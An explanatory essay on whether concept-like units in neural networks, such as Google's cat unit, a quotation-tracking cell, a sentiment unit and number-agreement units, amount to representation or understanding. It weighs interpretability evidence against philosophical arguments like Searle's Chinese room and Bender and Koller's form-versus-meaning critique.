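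Nobody has yet compared a recurrent network and a transformer of similar size on Karpathy's text, using the same interventions on both. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) describes as open the general question of whether compressing the past into a fixed-size state changes which concepts a model learns to represent and how cleanly it separates them.

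## What such units show about understanding

A researcher can trace how a network picks the right closing quotation mark without deciding whether the network understands what a quotation is. Public discussion of the cat unit included the question of understanding from its start in June 2012.

### The claims of 2012

Jeff Dean of Google told Markoff, "We never told it during the training, 'This is a cat,'" and added that the network had "basically invented the concept of a cat". Smithsonian Magazine's *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats* repeated the remark but left out the next sentence, in which Dean said the network probably had other units for "side views of cats". If Dean was right, the unit stood for a cat's face from the front. Anyone who has the concept of a cat knows that the front and side views belong to the same animal, but nothing in the experiment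 showed that the network connected them.

Andrew Ng, who led the research with Dean, compared the network to a baby shown nothing but YouTube videos for a week. As the Los Angeles Times paraphrased him in *Google’s artificial brain watches YouTube, learns to see cats*, the baby could not say that it had seen a cat, but the idea of a cat would have left an imprint on its brain. The comparison is fair in that neither the baby nor the network gets labels. But a baby who watches a cat turn around gets evidence that the front and side views belong to the same animal. Google's researchers took one still frame from each video, so their training data never showed a cat turning.

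Ng was also modest about the result at times. In Scientific American's *YouTube Exposure Means Network Knows Cats*, Ng said cats were just "one thing we happened to look for and found". Ng told Markoff of a "gut feeling" that researchers did not yet have the right algorithm.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, took the sceptical side in The New Yorker later that year. In his 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus acknowledged considerable progress in recognising speech and images and in playing games, but he raised ten concerns about deep learning and argued that artificial general intelligence would need other techniques as well. Dean and Marcus were partly addressing different questions, because a network can form a category without labels and still lack most of what intelligence requires.

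### Tests for representation

A more modest question than whether a single unit understands cats is whether it represents them, or whether its activation only correlates with their presence. Fred Dretske and other philosophers concluded that representation requires more than carrying information. A state must also have the function of indicating something, which it can then fail to do. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke from a stage machine is not an error, because smoke does not have the function of indicating fire.

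Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas of this kind into three criteria for the activations of a language model:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about a property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

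Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory, not a complete definition, and applies them to parts of a system. Whether the whole system understands anything is a separate question.

To test for information, an investigator trains a probe, which is a classifier that reads the property from the activations, and checks it on new inputs. The probe's success puts a lower limit on this quantity:

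information = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z before looking at the activations h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Half the IMDB reviews are positive, so the starting uncertainty is 1 bit. A threshold on the sentiment unit's activation classifies 92.3% of reviews correctly, which leaves at most 0.39 bits, so the unit carries at least 0.61 bits. The same calculation gives at least 0.12 of the 0.94 bits needed to sort Google's test images for the cat unit, and about 0.01 bits for the best unit in the untrained network. Even an untrained network can have a unit with a little information about cats, so passing this test means little unless the investigator requires a large amount of information.

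To test whether a network uses information about a property, Harding proposes an intervention that reduces that information and leaves the activations otherwise unchanged. The reduction must hold for every plausible way the rest of the network might read the information. If the network was using it, the output should get worse. Switching off a single unit can fail to meet these conditions, because copies of the information may remain elsewhere or the unit may also carry other information. It therefore matters that removing Lakretz and colleagues' plural unit worsened the network's performance only on sentences with plural subjects.

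Harding illustrates misrepresentation with an imagined case in which the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, the activations should indicate a verb, and changing them to indicate a noun should correct the classification. On this account, an activation is wrong because it leads later parts of the network to treat the input as something it is not.

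The table applies the three tests to the best-known units.

| Unit | Information | Use | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat unit | Tested: 74.8% accuracy, against 64.8% for always "no" | Not tested, and no later layer read the unit | Not tested |
| Quotation cell | Visible in coloured passages, but without a score | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sentiment unit | Tested: 92.3% accuracy, against 50% for guessing | Partly tested: overwriting the unit changed the mood of generated reviews | Not tested |
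| Number units | Tested: recordings show that they store the subject's number | Tested: removing one reduced agreement to about chance on the hardest sentences | Not tested directly, though some errors fit |

The cat unit responded to many images without cats, but nothing in the network acted on those responses, so it is hard to say that the network mistook anything for a cat. When Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment unit at −1, the network wrote complaints. That value is also hard to call a mistake, because there was no existing review for it to misdescribe.

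The number units come closest to passing the third test. In nested sentences, networks trained on Italian that had the same mechanism tended to give the inner verb the number of the outer subject. They had probably stored the outer subject's number correctly but applied it to the wrong verb. A cleaner test would be to let the network read "the boy near the cars", clear the singular unit, set the plural unit to its usual value after a plural subject, and check whether the network now preferred "greet". Gurnee and colleagues did something similar with Claude 3.5 Haiku when they replaced its character count, which changed where the model broke the line.

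*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes the third criterion. It argues that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success in a particular task, and that tying representation to a task makes claims about what a system represents less general. Dropping this criterion would not change the ranking of the four units much. The number units would still have the best evidence, and the cat unit and quotation cell would still lack any test of use.

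### The case for a kind of understanding

If a unit or direction passes all three tests, the model has the kind of internal structure that can be part of understanding, according to Beckmann and Queloz (2025) in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from the common philosophical idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects are connected, and they distinguish three levels of understanding.

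The lowest level is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects the many appearances of one thing through a single internal representation. The main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds to photographs of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. When Anthropic fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum activation, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge.

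Beckmann and Queloz consider the objection that any system that predicts text well will contain variables that correlate with whatever produced the text, and that such a variable need not be *about* the bridge. They reply that the feature has a causal role in the model's answers. They also draw on the argument that training gives internal states functions because it selects them for their effects, much as evolution selects organs. If a state's function is to represent the bridge, activating it in the wrong circumstances would be an error.

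The reply works better for some units than for others. As with the sentiment unit, fixing a feature at an extreme value is weak evidence of its role in ordinary use. The argument from function is more helpful for the number units, since training presumably kept them for helping to predict verbs. Google's training rewarded the cat unit's layer for helping to reconstruct the layer below with few active pools. It is unclear why that would make the unit's function to indicate cats rather than, say, a common arrangement of light and dark patches.

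The second level is state-of-the-world understanding, in which a model represents facts and can update them. The best example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. A move in Othello can flip several of the opponent's discs, so the list does not directly show who owns which square. Using linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from the model's activations with near-perfect accuracy. When they altered a disc in this internal board, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. These results are good evidence that Othello-GPT meets all three of Harding's criteria, including the one that nobody tested on the famous units.

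Karpathy's quotation cell is like a representation of a board with one square, because it tracks only whether the text is inside quotation marks. If the network used the cell, this would be a small instance of the same kind of understanding as tracking a full board.

At the third level, principled understanding, a model replaces many separate facts with a rule that generates them. Beckmann and Queloz describe a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, in which the count starts again from 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. At first the network memorised its examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

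Researchers found that the network had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle. For a sum a + b, the score of each candidate answer c on one circle is

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k sets how fast the position moves around the circle. The score is highest for the right answer, but one circle does not separate it well from all the others. The next table shows 55 + 71 on two circles, with speeds chosen for illustration.

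| Candidate answer | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.998 | 1.58 |

The slow circle hardly distinguishes 13 from 14, and the fast one hardly distinguishes 13 from 30, but their total is clearly higher for 13 than for 14 or 30. The trained network combined five speeds. Because the rule covers every pair of numbers, including pairs the network was not trained on, it is much better evidence of understanding than a unit that responds to one answer.

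This evidence counts against the view that language models only tally which words tend to follow which, but not against the view that no arrangement of internal states could amount to understanding.

### The Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) presented the best-known argument of that kind. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another. By following the rules, he could send out answers good enough to convince Chinese speakers outside that he understood the language. Since he would still understand no Chinese, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

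The argument applies easily to a quotation cell. Someone with a pencil and a list of weights could calculate the cell's gates for each character of a Russian novel and get a stored value of 0.999 without knowing that the value had anything to do with speech.

One answer, the systems reply, is that the person is only part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. People who attribute understanding to a network usually mean something similar, since hardly anyone thinks that a single unit understands singular nouns. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle replied that the person could contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Searle also objected that the systems reply would imply that minds are everywhere, because we could describe even a stomach as processing information.

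The first of these objections assumes that a person who carries out rules must share in any understanding that results. Defenders of the systems reply need not accept this. The objection about the stomach is more useful here, because answering it requires saying what distinguishes a real representation from a description imposed from outside. Tests like Harding's provide a partial answer. An investigator can remove a number unit's stored value and predict which sentences the network will get wrong, but calling a stomach's contents "information" allows no comparable prediction.

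According to the robot reply, the symbols in Searle's Chinese room lack meaning because nothing connects them to the world, and a robot's cameras and arms could provide that connection. Searle answered that the cameras would only give the person in the room more symbols. If he is right, training on photographs would not give CLIP or Google's network understanding either.

The underlying disagreement is about functionalism, the view that causal roles define mental states, whatever material plays those roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies this view as Searle's target. Beckmann and Queloz's evidence is about causal roles, so it can persuade only people who already think that causal roles matter. Searle's argument doesn't depend on how well any particular unit detects its concept, so it would apply equally to a cat unit with no misses and no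 false alarms.

### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a narrower argument, about training data. By form they mean the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. By meaning they mean a relation M between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across:

M ⊆ E × I

The relation M consists of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that it can evoke. Understanding an expression means working out the intent, which concerns something outside language. A model trained only to predict text is given expressions without the intents, so Bender and Koller argue that it can't learn M from any amount of text.

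Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. Two English speakers exchange messages over the cable, and the octopus learns to predict one speaker's replies so well that it can take over the conversation. It can handle small talk, and when the other speaker describes a new coconut catapult, vague praise is enough. But when a bear attacks and the speaker asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. When they tried a version of the bear question on GPT-2, it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

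The argument affects the four kinds of unit differently. Whether a character is inside quotation marks is a fact about form, so text contains everything a network needs to track it. If the argument is right, though, the network can't learn from form what quotation marks are for. Grammatical number is also partly formal, since a verb has to agree with "boys" whether or not anyone knows what boys are. The argument is a stronger objection to grand descriptions of the sentiment unit, which tracks the words people use when a product pleases them, because the training data didn't include the products or the pleasure itself. The argument doesn't apply to the cat unit, because Google's network learned only from pictures.

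Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn some meaning if its text came with other data, such as photographs or signs that a conversation had succeeded. Their argument therefore does not clearly apply to CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions. But CLIP mistook an apple labelled "iPod" for an iPod, so a model that connects words with things may still fail to tell a word from the thing it names.

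Some philosophers and computer scientists reply that meaning depends on how a representation functions within a system. Part of understanding "bachelor", for example, is connecting it with "unmarried" and "man", and text contains many such connections. As Harding notes in a survey of the debate, this doesn't explain how a word comes to refer to anything in the world. Ellie Pavlick's account also includes causal links to things outside the model, while Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest that later stages of training give language models tasks that involve the world.

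Translation is another problem for the argument. Bender and Koller mention systems that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages. They write that if these became as accurate as systems trained on translated sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. To keep that conclusion, they would have to accept that accurate translation does not require understanding either language. This position is consistent, but it makes performance a poor guide to understanding in their sense.

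Their prediction that a system trained on form will eventually fail a sensitive test is also hard to check on current models. Developers train many of these models on pictures, people's ratings of answers and the results of running code, so these models' successes do not show what a system can learn from form alone.

### Combining concepts

A person who has the concept of a cat can do more than recognise one. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed, roughly, that anyone who can think that the cat is hungry and that the dog is asleep must also be able to think that the cat is asleep and that the dog is hungry. He called this the generality constraint. On this view, a concept has to combine freely with the thinker's other concepts.

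A single unit can't show that a network understands how concepts relate, because it outputs only one number. In a network with a perfect cat unit and a perfect dog unit, both would be active for "the cat chased the dog" and for "the dog chased the cat". To tell the sentences apart, the network would also have to represent who did the chasing, perhaps with separate groups of units for separate roles, as Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986.

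The constraint therefore applies to a whole system, and testing it means changing one part of a thought while keeping the rest. Arora and colleagues did this on a small scale in their experiment with state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" units, the model still named a capital, but that of a different state. This is some evidence that the model combines a state with a relation instead of storing each answer whole, but one type of question is far from enough to show that it can combine concepts freely.

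A system can have a concept without combining it perfectly with others. The 61 Italian students in Lakretz and colleagues' study barely beat chance at spotting errors on the inner verbs of some nested sentences, though they surely had the concept of a plural. People can run out of memory when they try to use a concept they have.

A language model can get a sum right for some objects and wrong for others. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to add up three pencils, two pens and four erasers. It correctly answered nine in all three trials. When they asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten in all three. GPT-3 could evidently add 3, 2 and 4, and could write about chickens, but it did not reliably combine the two abilities.

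### Two networks, one skull

Kumar and colleagues suspect that such failures come from what they call fractured entangled representation. A concept is fractured if a network represents it in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if those pieces interfere with things that should be separate. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network represents each regularity once, reuses it wherever it applies and keeps independent things apart.

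Their main evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. An investigator can run every pixel through the network and display any hidden unit's activations as a picture too, instead of guessing what the unit represents from the inputs that activate it most.

One network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, while a program varied the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to copy the picture by ordinary gradient descent, and the two skulls look identical.

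The networks differ greatly inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, while in the copy it appears only at the output layer. Different units in the Picbreeder network correspond to the overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing single weights in that network could open the mouth or make the skull wink, but doing so in the copy produced meaningless distortions.

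A simplified example shows how this can happen. Let g be a bump that is zero more than one unit from its centre, and draw two eyes along a line in either of these ways:

brightness = g(|x| − 3)

brightness = g(x − 3) + g(x + 3)

Both formulas put one eye at 3 and the other at −3, and they give the same value at every point. But the first contains the number 3 only once, so changing it to 4 moves both eyes outwards. In the second, changing the first 3 to 4 moves only the right eye. No test of the finished picture could reveal this difference, but trying to alter the face makes it obvious.

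Kumar and colleagues tested whether the copy contains the same tidy features as directions across its units. They re-expressed the activations along their main directions of variation, and changed many weights at once in random directions. The copy still looked disorganised. They found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder images.

This is good evidence that a network with fragmented structure can produce correct output, but much weaker evidence about large language models. Each drawing network learned one picture, while a language model learns from a vast number of related examples, which may favour a shared solution. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more data might unify a network's representations, or might just add more fragments while the error falls. Their tests of language models mostly consist of a few striking prompts, each tried three times. GPT-4 answered the question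 about animals correctly, but we can't tell from its answers alone whether it had learned one general way of adding or just more separate ones.

*Are UFOs Real?* (2026) builds on this idea by training an autoencoder to model the regular patterns found in Picbreeder networks, then using it as an extra training objective to encourage similar patterns in other networks. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) links such structure to keeping old abilities while learning new ones. If that link holds more widely, fragmentation would matter for practical reasons, whatever one thinks about understanding.

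Beckmann and Queloz agree that language models contain a "motley mix" of mechanisms. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the final digits. In another study, a model had a circuit that followed the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that responded to the argument's content could outweigh it. As a result, the model was less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were implausible.

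Beckmann and Queloz interpret the mixture differently from Kumar and colleagues, as the example of Othello-GPT shows. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the model updates its board with many narrow rules, such as one that applies only if someone has just played on square A4 and two particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that these rules produce a board that the model keeps up to date and uses. Both descriptions can be true, so the disagreement is mostly about how far understanding requires a few general rules instead of many narrow ones. Beckmann and Queloz count the board as understanding of a kind, but they doubt that a model with so many shallow mechanisms deserves the trust we give to someone who works from a few principles.

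*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a similar split among philosophers of science. Some argue that a network with millions of separately adjusted weights does not use a small stock of reusable principles. Others cite networks that discovered simple structures covering their whole domain. The paper accepts both points, which suggests that networks should be examined case by case.

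### Two inferences to keep apart

A concept-like unit is not enough to show understanding. Even a unit that responds to cats themselves, and that the network uses, is little evidence that the network can combine the concept of a cat with other concepts. A good unit can, however, rule out a simpler explanation. A table of short strings could not produce a cell that stays on through a 230-character quotation, and ablating the number units showed that the network's verbs depended on a stored fact about the subject.

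Inferring a lack of understanding from missing or messy units is equally unsafe. Investigators who look for single units will miss concepts that a network stores as directions, as CLIP probably does with San Francisco. People also rely on shortcuts and several competing ways of thinking, so messy units do not rule out understanding. In Kumar and colleagues' skull example, a network produced good output without an orderly structure, but this does not show that every disorderly network lacks understanding.

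A model's output also provides evidence about understanding. Language models now prove mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and anyone who can follow a proof, or run a program that checks it, can confirm the result without knowing anything about the model's activations. These proofs would not persuade Searle, whose argument already assumes perfect performance. But they are relevant to Kumar and colleagues' expectation that fragmented representations would do most harm at the "borderlands of human knowledge", where training examples are scarce, because open conjectures lie in that region. Either the models' representations of mathematics are less fragmented than the representation of the skull, or fragmentation is less of an obstacle there than Kumar and colleagues feared.

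The limits of the 2012 and 2015 networks are no evidence against these proofs, because those networks had different designs and far less training.
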